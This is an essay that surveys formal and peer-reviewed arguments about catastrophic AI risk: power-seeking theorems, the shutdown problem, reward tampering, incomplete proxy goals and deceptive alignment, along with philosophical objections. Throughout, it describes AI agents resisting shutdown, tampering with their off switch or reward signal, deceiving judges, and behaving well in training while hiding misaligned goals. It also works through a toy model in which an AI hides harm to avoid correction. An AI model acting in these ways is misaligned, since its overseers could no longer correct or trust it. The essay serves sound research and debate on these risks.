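The best-known theorem is about a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a description of an environment in which an agent makes one choice after another. An MDP has states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another, which depends only on the present state and the action. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent collects the reward of every state it visits. A reward t steps from now counts γ^t as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

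Suppose a robot in a hallway can let someone switch it off, or go to the library or the garden and stay there. If the discount factor γ is very close to 1, the reward it collects on the way hardly matters, so its best choice is the final state with the highest reward. Let the rewards of the three final states be 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

| Off | Library | Garden | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
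| 3 | 1 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Library |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Library |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Garden |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Garden |

Four of the six orders make it best to stay on. With ten rooms to choose from, the share would be ten in eleven.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version, which NeurIPS published in 2021. Take two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′, where an outcome is the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. D "contains a copy" of D′ if swapping some of the states' labels turns D′ into part of D. In the example, D′ is {off} and D is {library, garden}. Provided that D and D′ share no states with the agent's other possible outcomes, an agent that maximizes its average reward satisfies

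P(D) ≥most P(D′)

Here P(D) is the probability that an outcome in D is optimal. "Most" means that, of all the possible ways to reassign the rewards among the states, at least as many favour D as favour D′.

The proof matches reward functions in pairs. For any order in which Off is best, swapping the rewards of Off and the library gives an order in which the library is best. Different orders stay different after the swap, so the orders that favour Off can't outnumber those that favour the library.

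Turner and colleagues also define power. The power of a state is the reward an agent could collect from there if it acted optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can't change it. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power is 1/2 when it is off, 2/3 when it can settle in either of two states, and 3/4 when it can settle in any of three.

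An action that leads to more power isn't always the best one for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going north-east to one with 2/3, but north-east is optimal twice as often. North keeps every destination available, but it is a detour for an agent that wants to reach a place to the north-east. The theorem also applies to harmless behaviour. A robot crossing a room with a vase will usually avoid breaking it straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options.

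The theorem does answer an objection from some researchers, including Yann LeCun, who had suggested that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine them as human. It also answers Roberts, who had doubted that a chatbot would want anything. The robot in the hallway has no wish to live, but it usually avoids being switched off because Off is only one of several places where the highest reward could be. The robot does need a reward function, though, and the theorem doesn't show whether a trained AI has anything like one.

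Turner's theorem is much weaker as a prediction, because it counts reward functions without accounting for how likely each one is. Suppose developers succeed 90% of the time in making Off the robot's best option when someone asks it to stop. Staying on is still better in four of the six orders, but the robot lets people switch it off 90% of the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. But they did not yet know when seeking power would disempower anyone else, which a model of catastrophe would need to show.

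### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are almost never optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that optimality isn't essential. The argument depends instead on the agent being *retargetable*, meaning that changing its goal can change what it does. A robot that picks the best room only most of the time still goes to the garden more often once we move the highest reward there, so the same swapping argument applies.

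That leaves the question of which goals training produces. Krakovna and Kramar addressed it in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, published in April 2023, the month Cowen began asking for models. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, which may differ from the reward its developers used. The goal could be any reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

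Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. They count the other states it could reach and keep returning to. The agent can collect the reward for shutting down only once, but it can collect the reward of any of these other states repeatedly. If there are n such states and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of its possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% when there are nine states.

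More states count when the agent is more patient. From their condition, we can work out that a state where the agent can stay forever counts if it is at most 22 steps away when γ is 0.9, or at most 459 steps away when γ is 0.99. A more patient agent therefore has more reasons to avoid shutdown, as in Saklakov's model of takeover.

The result assumes that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, each with the same probability. It also assumes that the agent saw none of the states it can now reach while it was in training, so its training does not constrain their rewards. Developers could weaken this second assumption by including shutdown requests in training, which would rule out many of the goals that lead an agent to resist them. The theorem also requires that no reward is negative, because an agent that received a negative reward for every further step would prefer to shut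 down. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask other researchers to relax them.

The first assumption has a serious problem. Suppose a neural network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and almost every function that gets the 992 examples right gets most of the others wrong. If training chose at random among those functions, the network would almost never learn to add, but networks trained this way do. Training is therefore more likely to produce some solutions than others, and nobody can yet predict from a count of possible goals which ones are more likely. CoinRun shows that training sometimes produces a goal the developers didn't intend, but we can't tell from one game how often this happens.

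Turner came to agree with critics of the theorems. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that an agent trained with rewards will not come to value reward above all else. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever made it notice rubbish and put it away, but doesn't give it the goal of maximizing its score. Another researcher had earlier compared optimal policies to a cheat sheet rather than a skill. Turner defended them at the time as a simplified starting point, but later called ignoring that criticism a serious error. By 2024 Turner said that counting possible goals provides almost no evidence that ordinary training will produce a scheming AI, and regretted spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems. Turner still worried about people deliberately building AI agents and giving them large projects, about misuse by governments, and about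 competition to automate decisions.

The theorems are useful for rebutting the claim that an AI would need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, but they give almost no help in estimating the probability of Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking.

### A goal that leaves something out

In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent picks up a goal by chance. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a NeurIPS 2020 paper, studies an AI whose goal people choose but state incompletely. It describes this as a principal–agent problem, the kind Cowen raised when he asked for a model of contracts with AIs, and compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because he had not excluded food.

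In the model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The AI's goal, or *proxy*, includes only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

In an example with invented numbers, a video app affects two attributes, the hours people watch (w) and their well-being (h). People's utility is 4w + h. The app can reach any combination in which h is at most 20 − 2^w, so each extra hour lowers the maximum well-being by twice as much as the one before. The AI's proxy is viewing time alone.

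| Hours watched | Well-being | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | −12 | 8 |
| 6 | −44 | −20 |
| 10 | −1,004 | −964 |

People benefit at first, so the app's early results would look good. After the third hour they begin to lose, and if viewing time could rise forever, their losses would have no limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove exactly when this happens. One condition is that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The other is that, for any level of utility u, the set of possible worlds in which people get at least u is *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. This means people can't make up for endless losses of one attribute with endless gains in another. When both conditions hold, any proxy that leaves something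 out will eventually push people's utility below any given level. If the second fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this isn't guaranteed.

Changing the app shows what each condition does. Suppose every hour of watching lowers people's well-being by the same 3 units. Their utility after w hours is then 4w + 20 − 3w = 20 + w, which rises without limit while their well-being falls, so the second condition fails. Or suppose the losses double as before, but a law stops the app from pushing well-being below 12. The AI then stops at three hours and leaves people with a utility of 24, which is more than they started with.

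Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and in every case people ended up worse off than at the start.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that the AI keeps optimizing a fixed goal and nobody intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain by revising the proxy at regular intervals. Someone who checked the app after two hours and added well-being to its goal would have kept all the benefits. The researchers also think their results support methods that discourage an AI from changing the world very much.

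To cause a catastrophe, an AI would need enough control over the world to reduce something essential, such as the food supply, to a fatal level, and it would need to keep people from correcting it. Recommendation systems may have harmed their users, but companies can still change what those systems optimize. The AI in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model never tries to prevent such a change, because it only raises the proxy.

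### When an agent interferes with its off switch

In *The Shutdown Problem* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Elliott Thornley proves three theorems about whether an agent would let people stop it. In the set-up, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes it, a button shuts the agent down, and the agent can leave the button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Thornley makes six assumptions. One is that the agent plans by *backward induction*, first working out its best final move and then reasoning back to the present. Another is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

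Suppose, for example, that the future is worth 10 to the agent if nobody presses the button and 4 if someone does. If the agent does nothing, the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

| Choice | Chance of a press | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 7.0 |
| Prevent a press | 10% | 9.4 |
| Cause a press | 90% | 4.6 |

This agent will protect itself from the button if it gives up less than 2.4 in value by doing so. If being shut down were worth 12 instead of 4, the agent would gain 0.8 by causing a press. An agent that deliberately got itself shut down would be less frightening but useless. An agent has no reason to prevent or cause a press only if being shut down and being left running are worth the same to it, or so nearly the same that tampering with the button would lose more value than it gains.

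Thornley's theorems are worrying because they suggest this balance is hard to keep in a useful agent. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), patience and the ability to discriminate between options are among the properties that strengthen the incentive to tamper. If staying on is worth 1 unit a day, an agent that looks 10 days ahead gains 0.4 × 10 = 4 by lowering the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. One that looks 100 days ahead gains 40. Developers could make an agent overlook small differences in value, but then it would also overlook slightly better ways to do its work.

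An obvious remedy is to drop the assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering. If developers gave it an aversion to tampering worth 5 units, the agent that looks 10 days ahead would leave the button alone, but the agent that looks 100 days ahead would not. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, whom *The Law of Stop* cites, concluded in 2025 that the aversion would have to be infinitely larger than anything the agent could gain from its task. Thornley has proposed instead that the agent have preferences only between futures where it runs for the same length of time. It would then try to do its work well today without preferring to be on or off tomorrow, so it would have no reason to give up anything to bring about either.

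Some experimental evidence now fits the prediction. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of an agent's behaviour into tests of how it responds to shutdown, cites a peer-reviewed 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, who found that some leading language models resisted shutdown when they had unfinished tasks. This doesn't show that the models reason as Thornley's agents do. A model might also resist because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, whatever was in the way.

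An agent can protect a button without taking over the world. It could, for example, hide a file from its operators, who might notice within an hour and unplug the computer. To conclude that a catastrophe would follow, we must also assume that the agent can block every means people have of stopping it, and that doing so involves disempowering nearly everyone.

### The dispute over instrumental convergence

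Philosophers have disputed whether any such theorem could support that last step. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that AIs would pursue enough power to disempower humanity. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) lists five challenges to the leading theorems. His 2026 paper concentrates on Turner's, because most of the later theorems build on it, and finds the same gap. This seems right, because the robot that goes to the garden has avoided only one state out of three, and the calculation doesn't show that the robot would hurt anyone to get there.

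In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out which choices a rational AI would tend to make if its desires were random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. He concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

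Such biases can be small. Suppose an agent can have an apple, a pear, or a coin toss between a plum and a fig, and it values each fruit at a random number between 0 and 1. If there were no bias, each option would be best a third of the time. The coin toss is best 29% of the time, because an average of two random numbers is rarely very high. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's tastes could predict only slightly better than chance that it would avoid the coin toss.

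Other critics attack the concepts the theorems try to capture. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that anyone who says power promotes an agent's goals has to explain what it means to promote a goal, and that the existing explanations don't support the frightening version of the claim. One explanation is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Stealing a car makes a traveller more likely to reach the station than standing still does, but less likely than taking a taxi. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their view conflicts with one of the biases that Gallow accepts, and it matters because an AI that didn't mind having its goals changed would be much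 easier to correct.

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes power and instrumental convergence, and concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He accepts that this may not help much in predicting what an AI will do, because we often can't tell which of its options offers more power without knowing its goals. But he argues that convergence becomes a better guide when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. He doesn't try to defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

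Suppose an agent can take either a key to three rooms or a key to two others. If each room is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take the first key only 60% of the time, so its choice is hard to predict. If it can instead take a master key to all five rooms, it loses nothing by doing so, whichever room it prefers. It would have a reason to refuse only if getting the master key meant giving something up, or if it objected to having it. A LessWrong commenter had reached much the same view in 2023, and thought that instrumental convergence matters mostly when one agent could overpower everyone else.

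This makes the theorems more relevant to a superintelligence than to today's systems, but it also makes them depend on a premise that none of them proves, which is that the AI is already close to absolute power. Without that premise, convergence gives little indication of whether the AI will seek such power. Even then, Thorstad's objection still applies, because the AI may have other values that count against seeking it.

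*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence, without averaging over possible goals. Gallow's doubts about random desires therefore don't affect this step. But the paper accepts his broader point that we can't predict what an AI will do if we know only the direction of an incentive and not its size. The same is true of Thornley's agent, which protects the button only if it gains more than it loses by doing so.

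The two sides now agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Almost no one on either side denies that power would be useful to many agents or claims that a theorem shows AI will take over. They disagree about how strong the tendency to seek power is. That depends on what training does to an AI's goals and how much power the AI could gain, which are both questions for experiments.

### Joining the theorems together

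These theorems describe different agents, so they can't simply be chained together into the model Cowen wanted. The chain would be that an incomplete goal becomes harmful if nobody corrects it, a useful agent has reasons to prevent correction, and most goals favour having more options. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent has exactly the goal that people gave it, while Krakovna and Kramar's acquires its goal at random. Thornley's agent weighs what it would lose by tampering with a button, which the other models leave out.

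Two of the theorems can be combined in a simple case. Suppose the video app's AI maximizes only viewing time. There is a 90% chance that its overseers will check it after two hours and correct its goal, holding viewing at two hours. Otherwise viewing rises to ten. Expected viewing is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 hours. If the AI could hide the harm and cut the chance of correction to 50%, expected viewing would be 6 hours, so it will hide the harm if doing so reduces expected viewing by less than 3.2 hours. For people, utility is 24 with correction and −964 without it.

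This small model contains a misaligned goal, a reason to deceive and a very bad result, and anyone can change the numbers. If the overseers learned how the AI reasons, they could check more often or make deception less worthwhile for the AI. But the most important number, the 50%, is invented. None of these theorems can establish whether a real AI could hide what it was doing from people who were looking for it.

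Compared with most replies, the research around the theorems also comes closer to the literature that Cowen said in 2025 was missing. Turner's paper led to several further theorems, Thorstad and Gallow criticized the ideas behind them, and Tarsney responded with a formal account. Gallow wrote his first draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, which warns people about AI and whose director Cowen had asked for a model. Gallow found one of the center's main arguments weaker than its proponents had claimed.

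## Peer-reviewed versions of the argument

Peer-reviewed papers on AI catastrophe appeared before Cowen asked for one. Nick Bostrom set out instrumental convergence in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, two years before *Superintelligence*, and even Thorstad, who doubts much of the case for AI risk, counts that paper among the academic defences of it. Bostrom's paper covered one part of the argument, while *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argued from the way an AI learns its goal through to a catastrophe. *AI Magazine*, a journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published it on 29 August 2022. It was the peer-reviewed paper that Richard Ngo named on Cowen's blog the following April.

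### An agent that takes control of its reward

The agent in the paper has to work out its goal from the rewards people send it. Cohen and colleagues argue that these rewards will always be ambiguous, because the agent can't tell whether people care about the thing they are rewarding or about the reward signal itself. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The reward might depend on the number on the box or on what the camera sees, and so far the two have always matched. The agent can find out which by holding a piece of paper marked 1 in front of the camera.

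Whether the agent should run this test depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose its normal work earns 0.7 per step and it gives the camera explanation a 10% chance. If that explanation is wrong, the agent earns nothing during the test and goes back to 0.7 per step afterward. If it is right, the agent earns 1 in every step, including the test. An agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead expects about 729 from testing and 700 from not testing, so it runs the test. An agent that plans fewer than 21 steps ahead expects more from continuing its normal work. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents as one possible way to avoid the problem.

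Cohen restated the paper's six assumptions in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay for the Future Fund contest that Bates also entered. They are roughly as follows:

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of explanations for how its surroundings work.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts on the result.
3. It doesn't dismiss in advance the explanation that its reward comes from the signal.
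4. It can test that explanation cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs the test. Once it knows that the camera matters, it gains by keeping a paper showing a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible, and people will want to take the paper away. The last two assumptions imply that it can probably stop them. Cohen and colleagues wrote for general readers in The Conversation article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

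That last step relies mostly on the fifth assumption, which is the hardest to accept. A grandmaster who starts with only a king and a pawn can lose to a beginner, and people start with control of the power stations and the weapons. The sixth assumption allows for this by requiring that the game be winnable, but the fifth treats it as winnable unless somebody proves otherwise. Cohen suggested supplying such a proof by sealing the AI and its operator in a box together until the task is over. One reader of the essay followed the argument as far as an agent interfering with its reward, but did not see how a catastrophe would result without further assumptions.

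Another objection drew on Turner's claim that an agent trained with rewards won't come to value reward itself. Cohen answered with the example of an agent that keeps facing unfamiliar video games and gets 50 tries at each. It can do well only by finding out what earns points and then pursuing that. A reader replied that a monk can know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse the drug. Cohen's example shows that a very capable agent must be *able* to pursue reward, but this ability may not control everything else the agent does, as the monk's refusal illustrates.

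The essay, which no journal reviewed, also estimates the probability of catastrophe. Cohen gave a 20% chance to enforced laws preventing dangerous AI, 28% to a small group of actors preventing it, 3% to nobody being careless, and 10% to the six assumptions failing often enough to avert catastrophe. These add up to a 61% chance of survival, leaving a 39% chance of catastrophe. Cohen meant the survival figures to be generous, and adding them as if they never overlapped is generous too. But they are judgements, like Carlsmith's, and the paper's peer review did not cover them.

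Cohen told readers that professional computer scientists had certified the argument as valid. One reader objected that referees mainly check that an author is not an obvious crank and that the paper is interesting. That is too cynical, but Refine later found serious errors in a tenth of the economics papers it checked, which suggests that acceptance is a fairly weak guarantee.

### From a forum post to a conference paper

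Ngo posted a version of his own paper, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, on the effective altruism forum in August 2022. A conference was reviewing the paper in April 2023 and presumably rejected it, because it appeared in 2024 at another conference, ICLR, which did not take submissions for that meeting until September 2023. If so, it is a rejected paper of the kind Cowen complained nobody ever cited.

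*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) makes a three-step argument. It assumes that developers build AGI much as they built ChatGPT, by training a large network on a lot of data and then adjusting it with rewards based on human judgements.

The first is that the AI learns to exploit its judges' mistakes. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball, and it learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping the ball. People can correct a mistake like that when they notice it, but this becomes harder once the AI has *situational awareness*, meaning it can use facts about itself, such as how people train it and what they are looking for. Ngo and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about its own design and training. An AI with this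 knowledge could choose to misbehave only where it expects nobody to notice, and punishing the cases people catch may teach it to be subtler.

The second step is that the AI acquires goals that carry over to new situations. OpenAI trained an earlier model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Harmful goals could carry over in the same way if they reliably accompany reward during training. For example, an AI might learn to gather resources because many tasks require them.

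The third step is that such an AI seeks power and hides that it is doing so. If an AI wants something its developers don't want and considers only the present, it will pursue that goal during training, and the developers' corrections will change the goal. If it plans ahead, it will behave well during training so that nobody changes its goal, then pursue the goal after deployment. Good behaviour in training is then no evidence of a good goal. This strategy requires the AI to tell training from real use. GPT-4 could tell with 100% accuracy whether a news article was too recent to be in its original training data, though Ngo and colleagues note that they tested only this kind of difference.

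| | Forum version (2022) | ICLR version (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Without substantial action, AGIs "will likely" pursue very undesirable goals | AGIs "could" learn misaligned goals |
| What counts as a goal | An outcome the AI robustly represents as valuable | The AI must represent outcomes, predict which plans lead to them, and consistently choose plans for the outcomes it favours |
| Timing | Superhuman AI likely soon after human-level AI | AGI may arrive within the coming decades |
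| New tests | None | Two tests of GPT-4's knowledge of itself and its training |
| How AI might take power | A section of the main text | An appendix |

The reviewed version claims less and defines its terms better. It also moves the part Cowen had asked about, how AI would end the world, out of the main text. This may be because of ICLR's nine-page limit on the main text, which the paper reaches, rather than because of the referees. A 2025 revision of the preprint, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), put the subject back. It sketches one scenario in which AI assistants gradually take over the decisions of large organizations, and another in which AIs design new weapons and get access to the factories that can make them.

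Ngo and colleagues say that deploying power-seeking AGIs would be an unacceptable risk even if nobody can forecast what those AGIs would do. That is a reasonable view about what to build, but it doesn't replace a model of the outcomes. They admit that many of their concepts are abstract or informal, and suggest that later researchers could formalize or test the hypotheses.

### Five premises from a philosopher

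Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, begins with a complaint much like Cowen's. Warnings about AI had usually come without systematic arguments, and most of the discussion was in blog posts, forums and think tank reports. Critics therefore had no clear target, and academics had little incentive to write careful objections to a forum post. The journal *AI & Society* put the paper online in 2024 and in print the next year. Its premises are these:

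1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they can build it, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds it, somebody will build a misaligned version.
4. If there is a misaligned version, some such AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Dung doesn't assign probabilities to the premises but invites readers to supply their own, which would give a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, as in Carlsmith's report.

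Dung supports the second premise by citing the money and military power at stake and the spread of technology. Computing gets cheaper and new methods spread, so if one laboratory can build such an AI, many others will be able to later. The number of developers also supports the third premise, because every one of them would have to succeed at alignment, probably on the first attempt, since nobody could correct an AI that had already taken over.

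The fifth premise is almost true by definition, though it looks like the boldest. Dung calls an AI "capable" of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried, so all the doubt about whether people could stop it belongs in the first premise. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that people can build AI that outdoes them at science, hacking and persuasion by 2100, but thinks such an AI would have only a 30% chance of defeating everyone else. That reader should give the first premise about 24%, not 80%. Carlsmith used separate premises for whether people build the systems and whether those systems disempower humanity. Dung's version is logically tidier, but it makes the most disputed step easier to overlook.

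The case for the third premise also weakens the first. If many groups have powerful AI, a misaligned system is more likely, but it has to overpower all the others, including any that are aligned. Dung argues that aligned AIs could protect us only if we were lucky in several ways. Alignment would have to be fairly easy, its methods would have to carry over from weaker systems to dangerous ones, the first developer would have to be responsible, and an early aligned AI would have to be able to stop the rest. But an aligned AI could do a lot of good even if some of these conditions failed. It might only need to ensure that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good, as in Goldstein's model of war.

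In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales examines the step that Dung put into a definition, assuming that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power and asking whether people would then lose theirs. One party can gain power without another losing it, since a new source of energy, for example, can make everybody more able to do what they want. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative.

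### Criticism in the journals

Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, disputes the claim that AI will improve itself until it is vastly more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the whole process, and that computers need physical resources. He also argues that large increases in computing power often bring only modest increases in ability.

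Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself makes it 50% more capable. If every later improvement also adds 50%, the AI is about 58 times as capable after ten rounds. If new ideas get harder to find, so that each improvement is only half as large as the one before, its capability never reaches 2.4 times its starting level, however many rounds follow. Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who expect something like the first case, which is fair because the conclusion depends almost entirely on how fast the returns fall.

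However, the objection doesn't affect every version of the argument. Dung cites Thorstad's work and replies that an AI could become capable of taking over through slower, steadier progress. Carlsmith had also avoided relying on rapid self-improvement. A slower takeoff would still give people more time to notice mistakes and respond.

"Existential risk from AI and orthogonality", by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon in the journal *Ratio*, argues that the case for catastrophe has a different weakness, which is that it uses "intelligence" in two senses. *Orthogonality* is the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. An AI that surpasses people at everything would have general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. But an AI that pursues a foolish goal forever has only instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving the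 goals it already has. In their view, a writer can't use the first sense to show that the AI will be powerful and the second to show that its goals could be terrible.

Dung replies that an AI might write excellent papers on ethics and have no motive to act on them. A takeover depends on skill at reaching goals, and an AI can have that skill whether or not it reflects on its goals. Dung seems to me to have the better argument about what is possible, but it doesn't show that bad goals are likely. For that, Dung relies on the difficulty of alignment.

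Bales tests a common argument for describing advanced AI with a utility function in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and will pay $1 for each trade it prefers. Someone can offer it these trades in turn and take $3, leaving it with the fruit it began with. Proponents argue that a sophisticated AI would avoid such losses, so it must act as if it maximized expected utility. Bales finds that this doesn't follow, because an agent could, for example, remember its earlier trades and refuse the one that would return it to its original fruit. Economists may still find it a useful simplification to give an AI a utility function, but they can't claim that intelligence alone guarantees the AI will act as if it had one.

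### Fields and kinds of paper

Cowen had suggested *Nature* or *Science*, and *Science* published two articles on the subject in the spring of 2024. In "Regulating advanced artificial agents", Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two colleagues argued that tests can't show a highly capable long-term planner to be safe, because it might behave well only while being tested. They wanted governments to stop developers from building such agents. In "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned of an irreversible loss of human control, and called on companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. Both articles were policy commentaries that reached far more scientists than *AI Magazine* does, but they proposed rules rather than presenting new research for others to test.

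"Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk", by Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, reviews the arguments from power-seeking and from rapid self-improvement, along with objections to each. It was published the same year in *Philosophy Compass*, a journal of survey articles.

| Field | Examples | Kind of paper | How it treats the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
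| Machine learning | Cohen and colleagues; Ngo and colleagues | Analysis of an idealized agent; position paper | Brief, or in an appendix |
| Philosophy | Dung; Bales; Thorstad; Müller and Cannon | Arguments, objections and a survey | Defended or disputed in words |
| General science | The two articles in *Science* | Policy commentary | A reason for regulation |
| Economics | Jones; Growiec and Prettner | Mathematical models | Mostly a probability that the reader supplies |

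Researchers within a field respond to one another's papers. Thorstad had criticized Carlsmith's report for not making some of its steps explicit enough. Dung set out to fix this, and Thorstad has since cited Dung. *Philosophical Studies*, which ran a special issue on AI safety, has published Thornley's theorems on shutdown, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks, and Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence. Southan and colleagues, Tarsney, and Thorstad continued the dispute over instrumental convergence in papers from 2025 and 2026.

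In machine learning, Ngo and colleagues cite Cohen's paper when they explain how an AI might fixate on its reward signal. Earlier, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had studied when an agent has reason to tamper with its reward and proposed ways to prevent it. Cohen and colleagues objected that one of these solutions works only if the agent already knows how its environment behaves. Marcus Hutter co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the researchers were testing the argument rather than defending a position.

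Corrections spread less well between fields. Dung answers a worry about messy AI psychology by saying that in standard reinforcement learning the reward function seems to determine the AI's final goal. Ngo and colleagues reject that assumption. In their paper, an AI's goals depend on what it learns and may differ from the reward. Their 2025 revision still presents Turner's theorem as a formal statement of instrumental convergence, and discusses it without mentioning the doubts that Gallow, Thorstad and Turner had already expressed. Cohen's dispute with Turner over whether agents pursue reward, which matters to all of these papers, took place mostly on Twitter and forums. Cohen did not think the other side's blog posts should count as part of the literature.

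### Whether worriers "still refuse"

Cowen's remark on *Conversations with Tyler* was wrong about the field as a whole. By the end of 2025, people worried about AI had published work in machine learning, philosophy and economics, and commentaries in one of the two journals he had named. The remark was more accurate about Yudkowsky, the only person Cowen named in that answer. Yudkowsky's main case for extinction in 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers he wrote with Nate Soares. None of the reviewed papers discussed here defends a probability near 99%.

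Cowen also doubted that referees would respond well to the worriers' ideas, but *AI & Society* accepted Dung's paper, which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The claims in Ngo's paper became more cautious before publication, but Dung's paper shows that a bold conclusion can pass review if the author states the premises clearly.

He was more justified in asking for a literature. Philosophers have made some progress towards one, mostly on whether an AI would seek enough power to disempower everyone. They have given much less scrutiny to whether an AI could take that much power from people who resisted. Cohen and colleagues assume that it probably could, Dung makes that ability part of a definition, and Bales, who examines the question directly, finds the case speculative.

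## Forecasting models of AI progress and the AI 2027 dispute over peer review

Some readers thought Cowen had overlooked existing models, and one on LessWrong named those of Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman. All three are explicit and quantitative, so Cowen could have inspected their assumptions. But as another reader pointed out, they forecast when AI will become powerful or how fast the economy will grow, and do not model harm from AI.

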